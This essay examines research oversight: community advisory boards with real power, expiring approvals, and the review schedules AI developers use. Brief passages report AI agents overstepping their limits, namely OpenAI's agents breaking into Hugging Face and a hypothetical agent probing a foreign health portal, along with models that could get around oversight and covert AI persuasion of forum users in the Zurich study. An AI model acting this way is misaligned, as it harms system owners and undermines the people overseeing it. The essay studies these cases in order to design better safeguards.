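California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The California law counts a risk as catastrophic at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the hypothetical hospital attack that is too small for OpenAI's definition would easily qualify. The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state and allows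 fines of up to $1 million per violation. But its list of critical incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and loss of control, so it may not include an agent that looks around a foreign health portal without hurting anyone.

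## Setting up a community advisory board with real power

Universities appoint their own IRBs, and the AI developers in the White House accord will choose their own auditors. A community advisory board is a standing group drawn from the people a study or system affects. Its members could counteract the drift toward protecting the institution from liability, because they would suffer the harm themselves and lose nothing if the institution were sued. Their power depends mainly on what the institution must do when they object.

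### From advice to a veto

The weakest boards only advise. They cost little to run, and researchers are more willing to show early plans to people who can't block them, so these boards suit studies with little risk. Most official rules require no more. The bioethicist Steel (2026) notes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that the FDA requires researchers to consult the community before emergency studies without individual consent, but not to do what the community asks. International guidelines for health research recommend only that researchers and communities agree in advance on who will have the final say.

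A community board with a right to a written answer can't stop a study, just like a board that only gives advice, but whoever overrules it must explain why by a set date. This takes little more effort than asking for advice, and a bad reason looks worse in writing than in a meeting. However, an institution can still send a polite reply and change nothing.

A veto is the only power a board can have that works reliably when the institution badly wants to proceed, but Steel makes a good case against it. Nearly every study imposes some risk or inconvenience on bystanders, if only heavier traffic near a clinic, so research would end if each of them had a right to refuse. Permission would have to come from the community as a whole, and Steel argues that in a democracy the community has already given it through the laws that govern research.

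Steel also doubts that anyone can say where a community ends. A French trial tested an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The trial could affect gay men who weren't in it, which seems to give them a say. But it could also increase antibiotic resistance, which would affect everyone in France who has sex. Steel makes an exception for groups whose government plainly can't speak for them, such as a persecuted minority, though even there he would let some research proceed without permission.

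This argument works well for a regulated drug trial but less well for much AI research. A legislature that has never considered secret persuasion experiments by companies has hardly consented to them on anyone's behalf. Steel also gives great weight to the health gains lost to delay, but postponing an experiment on forum users usually does much less harm.

Community members with a veto, like IRB members, are blamed more for approving a harmful study than for blocking a useful one, so they may refuse too many studies. A veto is easiest to justify when the group is easy to identify, would bear most of the harm, and would lose little by waiting.

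### What health research has tried

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) first required community advisory boards for clinical trials in 1987, in response to AIDS activism, according to *Engaging with Community Advisory Boards (CABs) in Lusaka Zambia*. Its infectious disease institute now requires them in all the programs it sponsors. Accounts differ on whether boards are responsible for protecting participants. The Lusaka article lists this among their roles, along with arguing for fair compensation when a trial injures participants, while *Capacity of community advisory boards for effective engagement in clinical research* states that boards are not responsible for the "ethical protection of subjects". Anyone invited to join a board should ask which description applies.

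#### The tenofovir trials

In 2004 and 2005, researchers wanted to know whether tenofovir, a drug for treating HIV, could also prevent infection if taken daily. They planned to recruit 960 sex workers for the Cambodian trial, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. Protesters wanted medical care and insurance for women who became infected during the trial or were harmed by the drug, according to Singh and Mills (2005), in *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*. The protesters also complained that the women had had little say in the trial's design.

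Insurance was the main obstacle to agreement because NIH, one of the funders, could not commit money beyond the end of the trial. Steel writes that the researchers did pursue the matter, but privately, so people at the public meetings felt stonewalled. In July 2004 Cambodia's prime minister stopped the trial before it had enrolled anyone.

In Cameroon, the researchers had interviewed women who were likely to enroll but refused to identify them, to protect their privacy. Outsiders couldn't check that the consultation had taken place, and some suspected a cover-up. Activists also complained that the trial had five counselors for 400 participants, a claim that could be checked. Rumors spread that the pills contained HIV. The health ministry halted the trial in February 2005. An official inquiry found that the rumor was false and recommended letting the trial resume once its sponsors had fixed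 some administrative problems.

Singh and Mills put much of the blame for the controversies on irresponsible protest and reporting, though they also wanted investigators to do more than make token gestures. *HIV prevention clinical trials' community engagement guidelines* attributes the controversies to unethical design and procedures, which HIV advocates had documented. Both explanations can be partly right, since the demand for insurance was reasonable but the story about infected pills was not.

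Both trials had consulted people, but that gave nobody a right to an answer. A duty to reply in writing would have suited the Cambodian dispute. A reply such as "NIH cannot pay for care after the trial ends" would have been disappointing, but the sex workers' union could have taken it to the trial's other funder, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. Instead, the union's main recourse was to get a politician to cancel the trial. The cancellation may have done serious harm, since later trials showed that such drugs prevent HIV very effectively when people take them consistently. Steel thinks the delay probably led to many infections, though he concedes that better engagement might not have saved these trials.

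#### The Navajo and San models

The Navajo Nation has a formal veto through its Human Research Review Board, which was founded in 1996 and governs health research within the Nation's territory. The board's policy is to keep people there free from research that is "unreasonably harmful, intrusive, ill-conceived, or otherwise offensive". Its *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* set out twelve phases, which start with finding a community partner and continue through the findings, the manuscript and the transfer of the data. Outside studies at Diné College, the Nation's own college, need the board's approval, according to the college's *Navajo Nation IRB* (2025).

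This is a government's IRB, not just an advisory board. Its power comes from the Nation's jurisdiction over its land, which a patients' group or an online forum doesn't have.

Such thorough review takes time. For *Diné traditional medicine use and wellbeing among navajo adults*, a survey during the Covid pandemic, researchers needed approval from two regional councils, 16 local chapters, an association of traditional healers, the Navajo board and the University of Arizona's IRB. The Navajo board took eight months to approve the draft paper they sent it in May 2024. *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research* reports that researchers sometimes see the time as a barrier but may misjudge a community's risks without such a review.

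A community's board can also protect an institution. *Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* describes another tribe's rules, which let it deny publication of approved research that might harm its members, its resources or "the Tribe". If a university could stop papers that might harm its resources, critics would say its review had drifted into protecting the university. The tribe has a better claim to this power because it is both the community being studied and the government. But its rules could still block a study of how tribal officials treat their staff, just as a university with the same power could block a study of its cleaners.

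The San peoples of southern Africa have set rules for researchers without a government's powers. In 2010 scientists published genetic data from four San men who had consented individually, and San leaders objected that nobody had consulted their organizations. In 2017 the South African San Institute published the San Code of Research Ethics, which asks researchers to show respect, honesty, fairness and care, and to get the San Council's approval at each stage from the first idea to publication. The code is not a law, so it depends on universities and funders honoring it, or on San people refusing to take part in studies that ignore it.

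### What studies of these boards have measured

Most of the research consists of interviews. For *A place at the table* (2016), Safo, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed minority members of the board at one HIV research center. They felt like "token" members and thought researchers lacked respect for community organizations' interests. For *Diverging perspectives on the role of a community advisory board*, Lesch, De Wet and colleagues interviewed 20 people connected with one HIV prevention center in South Africa.

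*The role of community advisory boards in community-based HIV clinical trials* draws on ten interviews and on focus groups with 18 people in Tanzania, including board members, researchers and IRB members. They credited boards with improving consent, weighing risks, calming rumors, and recruiting and keeping participants. But board members also had to deal with people who thought they were profiting from the trials rather than acting as representatives.

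When a community advisory board recruits participants and calms rumors, it helps the researchers at least as much as the community. *Community Engagement and Collaboration between Researchers and Community Stakeholders*, about malaria and schistosomiasis projects in South Africa, quotes a traditional leader on the local committee describing its duties to residents: "We always remind them to cooperate". A committee with that duty does more to promote the research than to hold anyone accountable.

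These studies did not measure whether participants suffered less harm, and interviews can't show it. Steel cites a 2025 synthesis of reviews, which found that most evidence on the effects of public involvement comes from people recalling projects they took part in. The case for community boards therefore rests on reasoning and on particular disputes. A research center that has its board's old minutes could gather better evidence with little effort by coding the changes the board asked for, as testers can code an IRB's conditions, and recording which ones the researchers made.

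### Advisers at technology companies

Technology companies have mostly appointed experts to their advisory boards rather than affected people. They need psychologists who can explain how a chatbot might deepen a teenager's depression, but they also need teenagers who can explain how they got past the age check. A psychologist also can't consent to anything on a teenager's behalf.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Digital Health* (2019), Google wanted outspoken people who would "stress test" a policy it had already written, and did not intend any of them to represent a particular group. Time reported that within a week one member had declined and Google's staff were petitioning against another. On April 4 the company ended the council, writing in an update to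 *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that it could not "function as we wanted". The council ended too soon to test whether Google would take its advice, but it showed that a company that picks every member itself can face protests over its choices, because each one looks like an endorsement.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test because its AI ethics board worked with the company for about four years. The board persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off its cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). In spring 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of Taser-armed drones, which were meant for situations where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

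A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and public places. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said he had begged the chief executive not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). Nine members resigned on June 6, four days after the announcement, and MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that the company had halted the plan.

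Public resignation therefore gave members real power, but they could use it only once. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Axon called the test early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted to see the evidence but no longer had a board through which to request it.

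Axon's new council includes community leaders and restorative justice advocates, which is an improvement in membership. But according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council sees only a limited number of early-stage products each year, so whoever chooses the products can keep awkward ones away from it.

In October 2025, OpenAI named eight experts on mental health, child development and technology to a council. Its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), states that the company remains responsible for its decisions. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults.

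When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. They feared unhealthy emotional dependence and expected minors to gain access. OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead. Its age detection had at times mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could give as many as 12 million minors access.

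OpenAI later shelved the feature, and it still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The outcome so far matches the council's advice, but the advice may not have caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble filtering out illegal material and that employees objected. Investors also asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain, and The Next Web says this may have been decisive. If so, users were protected because their interests happened to match the company's. It would be easier to tell whether the council's advice made a difference if OpenAI had published a reply to it.

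### Choosing the members and the rules

**Who counts as the community.** Steel is right that no community has a natural boundary, but a board doesn't need a perfect one. Its founders can ask who would bear the most harm per person and who couldn't easily avoid it, and give everyone else a chance to comment. This approach also helps with a general-purpose model, which has no single community, because its developer can set up a board for a particular use, such as one of parents and teenagers for a chatbot's age limits or one of job applicants for a hiring tool. For a danger that could reach everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, elected governments represent people better than any board. The committees of company directors planned under the White House accord don't serve as community boards, because directors aren't affected people in this sense.

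If the company picks the board's members, it can choose people who will agree with it. Community organizations can nominate members instead, though they may send the same few professionals every time. A lottery is the hardest method to rig, but it can miss the people most at risk. If one forum user in ten has survived a sexual assault, three seats filled by lot have a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of including no survivor. Reserving seats for survivors solves that problem. In the Navajo case, a committee of the Nation's elected council appoints board members to three-year terms, as in the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education, and Human Services Committee* (2025). Appointment by elected politicians gives a board some democratic authority, but the board may go easy on those politicians.

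**Pay and terms.** In *Design Justice in Action*, a project on HIV and drug use among young people in the criminal justice system, the eleven board members each received a $20 gift card per one-hour meeting. That is too little for someone who has to read a long protocol first, and low pay favors people with free time. High pay invites the suspicion that Tanzanian members faced. It is reasonable to pay members an ordinary hourly wage for both reading and meetings, regardless of how they vote. A fixed term that the institution can't cut short or renew also gives members less reason to please it.

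Board members should see a plan before anyone announces it, while the researchers can still change it easily. They also need time to meet without the researchers. *Community engagement group model in basic and biomedical research* describes a board that advises an HIV cure program, reviews protocols and consent forms, and can hold members-only meetings. Even so, as Steel points out, a pamphlet on trial design won't make a layperson the researcher's equal, so a small budget to hire an independent expert may help more than training.

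Companies worry that members will leak secrets, but they can show outsiders a sensitive plan well before launch, as Axon did when its board considered the drone project for more than a year. A confidentiality agreement can cover code and business plans, as long as it expires and doesn't stop members from reporting a danger or publishing their vote.

Community participation most easily becomes symbolic after the board raises an objection. The board should record each objection, the reply and what changed as a result, and publish the record once a year. If a company has rejected every serious objection for two years, its board has no real power, even if its charter grants it some.

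A community board also shouldn't replace an IRB. In *How could research ethics governance better support participatory, transdisciplinary, and transformation-oriented research?*, Huang and Wittmayer consider a system in which community protocols take precedence over university review. They acknowledge that this system might compromise academic independence and overlook long-term effects, and that clinical research would still need outside safeguards.

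### A board for a persuasion experiment

In this invented example, a university team wants to test whether AI-written comments change the minds of people on a debate forum with 200,000 members.

The board has seven voting members. Three are drawn by lot from volunteers who joined the forum at least a year ago, so nobody can join just to get a seat. The moderators choose one of their own. Outside support organizations nominate two members from the groups that the topics could hurt most. These six choose the last member, someone with experience in research ethics and no tie to the university. The university pays each member $40 an hour for about 20 hours, or about $5,600 for all seven, from a fund that the research team doesn't control.

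| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The board receives the full plan, the AI's instructions, sample comments and a list of the data to be collected on users |
| 14 | The board sends its questions |
| 21 | The researchers answer in writing |
| 35 | The board votes and sets its conditions |
| 42 | The researchers answer in writing any advice they reject |
| 30 days after the experiment | The researchers tell users what happened, and the board publishes its objections and the replies |

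The study can't start without the board's approval, which takes four votes. If both members from the exposed groups vote no, approval takes the votes of all five other members, so a simple majority can't override the people with the most to lose.

The researchers must follow the board's conditions on three subjects: whether the AI may claim an identity or a history, whether it may profile users from their old posts, and how users will learn about the study. Users in the Zurich experiment had most reason to complain about these points. The researchers may refuse the board's advice on everything else, such as the length of comments, if they explain why. Once the experiment is running, any three board members can pause it for a week while the board meets.

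If the board misses its vote, it gets two more weeks, and then the moderators decide alone. This prevents members from blocking a study by not turning up.

Seven people can know about the study without spoiling it, as long as the researchers exclude their posts from the data. The other users still haven't consented, so the board might require a notice that researchers may test AI comments at some point in the next six months, with a button for opting out. The notice would give users a choice, though it would also make them a little more suspicious than usual and the results somewhat less realistic.

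The board needs a way to enforce its veto. The citizens' group that oversees research on exposures from the Fernald nuclear weapons plant in Ohio has leverage because it controls the records that researchers want (*Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*). A forum can ban accounts, but it can't ban bots nobody has noticed, so the university should hold back the study's funding until the board approves it. Researchers should also sign agreements that still apply if they leave the university. None of this would stop someone who never tells the forum and doesn't need the university's money, though that person could no longer claim there was nobody to ask.

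## Making approvals expire unless renewed

In the last example, the forum's advisory board votes once, on the AI it sees in the first weeks. If the researchers switch to a more persuasive model a month later, the board has approved a system that is no longer running. An expiring approval, also called sunset-and-renewal approval, lapses on a set date unless the applicant renews it.

A project whose approval expires stops unless the applicant makes the case for it again, while a monitored project continues until someone with the authority to stop it notices a problem. If the Zurich committee's approval had lapsed after six months, the researchers would have had to describe their reported switch to personalized arguments or stop citing the approval in their draft paper.

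Expiry also moves the work of gathering evidence to the applicant, who usually knows the system best. It spares reviewers from having to accuse a colleague of something to halt an approved study, because any of them can ask for a renewal form instead.

### Continuing review and the 2018 change

The nearest precedent is continuing review. For decades the Common Rule required a board to re-examine every study it oversaw at least once a year. Under OHRP's 2010 guidance, if a board missed the deadline, the research had to stop and the researchers could not enroll anyone new. People already in the study could continue only if that was in their best interests, for example because the trial drug was helping them.

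A revision of the Common Rule, published in the Federal Register (2017), dropped continuing review for most minimal-risk studies (those eligible for expedited review) and for studies whose only remaining work is analyzing data or collecting results from participants' ordinary medical care. Other studies still need renewal at least yearly. Most of the revision took effect in January 2019, but according to a notice on govinfo, institutions could stop the yearly reviews from July 2018 because the agencies behind the rule counted the change among three that reduced burden. The FDA's separate regulation still required yearly review then.

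The official announcement, which appears in Valdosta State University's *Final rule enhances protections for research participants, modernizes oversight system*, justified the change by saying "such review does little to protect subjects" in certain cases. That is plausible, but there was little evidence either way. The HHS inspector general had reported in 1998 that boards did only minimal continuing review. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of any review procedure, so nobody knew how many problems the yearly reviews caught, or how many they would have caught if done well.

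The best argument for the change is that a board's time does more good on riskier studies. Suppose a board oversees 500 minimal-risk studies, 1 in 200 develops a problem each year, and each renewal takes two hours. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the problems, they spend 1,000 hours to find two. Suppose the same board also has 50 riskier studies, 1 in 10 develops a problem each year, and each renewal takes five hours. At the same catch rate, reviewers find four problems in 250 hours. A board that is short of time should drop renewals for the minimal-risk studies.

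Without renewal, ethics committees rely on researchers to report what happens in a study, and researchers often don't. *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials* (Kasenda et al., 2014) followed 1,017 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved. Researchers abandoned 253 of them and told the committees about only 96. Most of the unreported endings were probably harmless, since the most common reason for stopping was that too few people signed up. But if researchers don't tell a committee that a trial has ended, the committee is also unlikely to hear about changes to it.

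### How often renewal fails elsewhere

Data monitoring committees are the most rigorous of the comparable arrangements. These groups of independent experts review a clinical trial's results while it is still running, usually when the researchers themselves can't see them. Many use stopping rules that the trial's statisticians set before the first patient enrolls. Under one common rule with five planned reviews, the committee stops the trial for benefit at the first review only if chance would produce so large a difference at most about five times in a million. By the last review, the threshold is about four in a hundred. In 2002, the committee for an American hormone therapy trial of more than 16,000 women recommended stopping it after breast cancer cases crossed a boundary set in advance.

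Strictly speaking, this is monitoring rather than renewal, because the trial continues if the committee says nothing. But a renewal rule can also use a threshold fixed beforehand, which makes it hard for reviewers to talk themselves into carrying on. Trials are rarely stopped early. Montori and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, found that the share of trials in leading medical journals that were stopped early for benefit rose from 0.5 percent in the early 1990s to 1.2 percent in the early 2000s. That count leaves out trials stopped for harm.

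Nuclear regulators almost never refuse to let a reactor keep running. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that operators reassess the whole plant against current safety standards about every ten years. In 2021 France's regulator let the country's 32 oldest reactors run past 40 years, provided the operator made a long list of improvements. American reactor licenses expire after 40 years and can then be renewed for 20 years at a time. By the early 2020s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had renewed the licenses of most American reactors and had issued no final refusal on safety grounds.

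An American reactor license stays in force past its expiration date if the operator applies for renewal early enough. The license for one reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, was due to expire in 2013, but the reactor kept running legally until the commission renewed the license in 2018. It closed two years later under a settlement with the state.

A low refusal rate has two possible explanations. Operators may repair their plants because the renewal date is approaching, so the review has an effect before it begins. Or regulators may feel unable to close a plant that supplies a city's electricity. The French conditions are evidence for the first explanation, and Indian Point at least hints at the second. So anyone judging a renewal system should count the changes applicants made beforehand and the conditions reviewers added, as well as the refusals.

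Legislatures refuse renewal more often. Texas abolishes most of its state agencies on a set date, usually every twelve years, unless lawmakers renew them. Lawmakers have kept most agencies, but since the late 1970s they have abolished several dozen outright and merged or moved dozens more. An agency is easier to close when another can take over its work, which suggests that refusing renewal depends on having an alternative.

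Expiry can end good things as well as bad ones. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. No one had to show that the ban had failed, or even vote against it.

### How long a problem lasts

The useful measure of a review schedule is how long a problem survives under it. Suppose reviews come every *T* months, and each has a probability *d* of catching a problem that already exists. A problem that arises at a random time waits *T*/2 months on average for the next review. On average it takes 1/*d* reviews to catch it, so after the first one it lasts for another (1/*d* − 1) intervals. The total is

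*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) months.

| Schedule | Chance of catching a problem at each review | Average life of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, careful | 80% | 9 months |
| Quarterly, hurried | 20% | 13.5 months |
| Quarterly, somewhat better | 29% | 9 months |
| Every six months, careful | 80% | 4.5 months |

Four hurried reviews a year are therefore worse than one careful review. To match it, the hurried reviewers would have to raise their detection rate from 20 to about 29 percent.

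The formula overstates the benefit of frequent reviews because it treats each one as an independent chance to catch a problem. If the renewal form has no question about whether children are using the product, the fourth reviewer will miss them for the same reason the first did. Changing the reviewers or the questions from time to time helps more than the formula shows.

The formula also helps to judge Anthropic's decision, after a late round of tests, to extend the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. If its quarterly tests would have caught half of all problems, a problem would have lasted 4.5 months on average, and half-yearly tests would need to catch 80 percent to do as well, which is possible. But if the quarterly tests already caught more than two thirds, even perfect half-yearly tests could not match them. Anthropic would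 need to know its detection rate to tell which case applied.

### Why approvals of AI go out of date

A drug's chemical structure stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI system can change during a study. Suppose a hospital's IRB approves a study of a chatbot that answers patients' questions after surgery. In March the supplier replaces the underlying model. In May the researchers let the chatbot book appointments, and in July they open the study to 15-year-olds. By August the study's model, tools and users all differ from those the board approved.

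The Common Rule requires researchers to get approval before they change a study, but universities don't agree on which changes are minor enough for expedited review. *Minor Changes to Previously Approved Research* (Resnik, Babson and Dinse, 2012) collected the policies of 184 leading US research universities. Just over half defined a minor change, and nearly a third gave neither a definition nor an example. The definitions varied considerably. A researcher could reasonably think that a supplier's update isn't a change to the study, or might never hear about it.

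A model can also become more dangerous without being changed, as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to better software. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. This is a good reason to put an expiry date on every approval, including approvals of systems that nobody plans to change.

### What the developers' schedules require

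Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down when they will reassess a model, and the schedules differ a good deal.

| | Regular interval | Earlier assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months | When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analyzed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
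| OpenAI | Every six months, a decision on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Before a new frontier model or a major change in how people can use an old one, and after events that undermine the case for a model's safety |
| Google DeepMind | None for most models | When a new version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety |

Anthropic's rules for itself come closest to a renewal, because each Risk Report covers released models even if they haven't changed. The company must also discuss whether its decisions between reports to use risky models internally still seem reasonable. Anthropic still listed this version of its policy as current on December 2, 2026.

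OpenAI's six-month rule, which comes from the document it wrote to meet its legal duties, has large exceptions. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception doesn't account for changes in who uses the model. A separate rule partly covers this by calling for an update to reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act when new uses materially increase the risk. The second exception would make sense if the new model always replaced the old one, but developers often keep selling both.

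Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the September 2025 version and was still the newest edition five months later, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google assesses a new model before its first external release, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its danger levels, meant to give warning if a model might reach one before the next assessment. If a model becomes able to get around basic oversight, Google promises to assess the risk periodically but states no interval. Google reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

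Permission doesn't lapse under any of these schedules if the company misses an assessment. A new model has to pass a review before release, but a released model stays available unless somebody decides to withdraw it. When Anthropic's tests were late, the company responded by publishing a note and lengthening the interval between tests.

OpenAI has come closer to real expiry in its own laboratories. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped certain research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each one to decide whether it could safely resume. Many were still waiting in mid-August 2026. OpenAI also described a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if its new monitoring system raises a serious alarm and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like an expiring approval, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who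 want to continue, but only after an alarm.

The company could extend this to released models with little extra work. Under its legal framework, it already records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. It could promise that permission would end when any of those conditions arose.

### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah took the opposite approach in October 2026, when it let an AI from Nolla Health begin prescribing acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then physicians check a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

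Loosening oversight as the record grows is reasonable for a short list of creams and gels, where a mistake is unlikely to be grave. But 500 patients is a thin record. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would be only about a 39 percent chance that the first 500 patients included anyone it had harmed. Those patients are also evidence only about the version of the AI that treated them, so if the company later replaces the model, it would be sensible to return to the first stage, at least for a while.

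In *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a three-stage framework that matches ethical and regulatory review to an AI project's maturity and potential effect on people. They argue that AI development is iterative and that AI shifts risk from individual participants to the larger populations its decisions affect. On that reasoning, a tool that has only read old X-rays needs less review than the same tool once doctors act on its answers. The Utah pilot loosens oversight with each patient treated, while this framework would call for more review as the possible effect on people grows.

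The two ideas can be combined by giving each stage its own expiring approval. For example, a team would have permission to test its tool on old records until June, and would have to apply again to use it on patients. After using it on enough patients, the team could ask for lighter checks. If approvals don't expire, a project can drift from one stage into the next without anyone deciding that it should.

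### A renewal rule

The table gives an invented rule for the hospital's chatbot study.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Date | Approval ends after six months or 2,000 patients, whichever comes first |
| Triggers | A new model version, a new tool, a new group of patients or a serious injury brings the date forward to two weeks from the event |
| Evidence | A list of everything that has changed, the original safety tests repeated on the current version, all complaints and injuries, and 150 randomly chosen conversations read by a nurse outside the team |
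| Threshold | The board refuses if more than 1 in 200 test answers tell a patient with a warning sign to wait |
| If the board is late | One 30-day extension with no new patients, after which approval ends |
| Safe stop | New patients go to the nurses' phone line at once, and current patients move to it within a week |

The triggers define a material change by listing examples, so the researchers don't have to decide what is minor. They will work only if the hospital's contract requires the supplier to announce updates. If the hospital has a community advisory board, the evidence should also include its comments. After a serious injury, the board should be able to suspend the study immediately, without waiting two weeks.

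If 2 percent of conversations contain a dangerous answer, a nurse who reads 50 has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one, and a nurse who reads 150 has a 95 percent chance. With a review every six months, reading 150 conversations instead of 50 cuts the average time the problem lasts from 6.4 months to 3.3, about as much as doubling the number of reviews would. This assumes that the nurse recognizes a dangerous answer when she sees one.

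A board needs a planned way to stop a project if it is to refuse renewal. Someone who relies on a chatbot or a trial drug can suffer if it disappears overnight, and a board that knows this will renew almost anything. OHRP's exception for participants who benefit is one way to handle this. A company often has an easier option, which is to move users back to the last version that passed review. But it can't recall a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. An expiry date has no effect on such a model, so the board has to rely entirely on its review before publication.

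### Objections to renewal

Renewal adds paperwork, and the history of continuing review shows how little a yearly form can achieve. But how much time renewal takes depends on its design. A study in which nothing can change, such as an analysis of old records, doesn't need a renewal date. In other studies, researchers can rerun most tests automatically, and reviewers only need to read what differs from last time. A board that lacks the time or staff to do this properly should review less often and more carefully, as the formula shows. Some of the paperwork also protects the institution more than anyone else. For example, a renewal form that requires new signatures but no report of injuries reflects a drift toward limiting liability.

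The objection that renewal becomes automatic once people depend on a system is harder to answer. This happened to some degree with nuclear plants, and an AI product with millions of users has the same advantage, as well as a company promoting it. It helps to plan a fallback, to fix the threshold before anyone has money at stake, and to measure the reviewers. An institution could add ten old files with known faults to a year's renewals, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch. That gives a rough value for *d*, much as GAO's suggestion of mock protocols would for first reviews. If reviewers catch only two of the ten, their renewal of every real file is not reassuring.

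The most serious objection is that an institution could use expiry to stop research it dislikes without anyone having to sign a refusal. A university that would be embarrassed to block the study of its cleaners could let the approval run out while the board asks for one more document. Companies could do the same to studies of harm to their users, and Meta's researchers have already complained of long legal delays to such work.

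Whether an approval expires by default should depend on who is at risk. If a project exposes people to more than minimal risk, or could change in ways that do, its approval should expire unless the board renews it. A minimal-risk study should be able to continue without renewal. When a board refuses approval, it should have to cite a risk to participants or other affected people, and researchers should be able to appeal to an outside panel. An expired approval should never prevent researchers from publishing what they learned while it was valid.

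The 2018 change to the Common Rule already gives a university one less chance to stall the cleaner study, because most minimal-risk studies no longer need continuing review. A board can still require yearly renewal of such a study, but it must record why. If a board has kept renewal for the studies that could embarrass its university and dropped it for the rest, a reader can see from those records which studies worried it.
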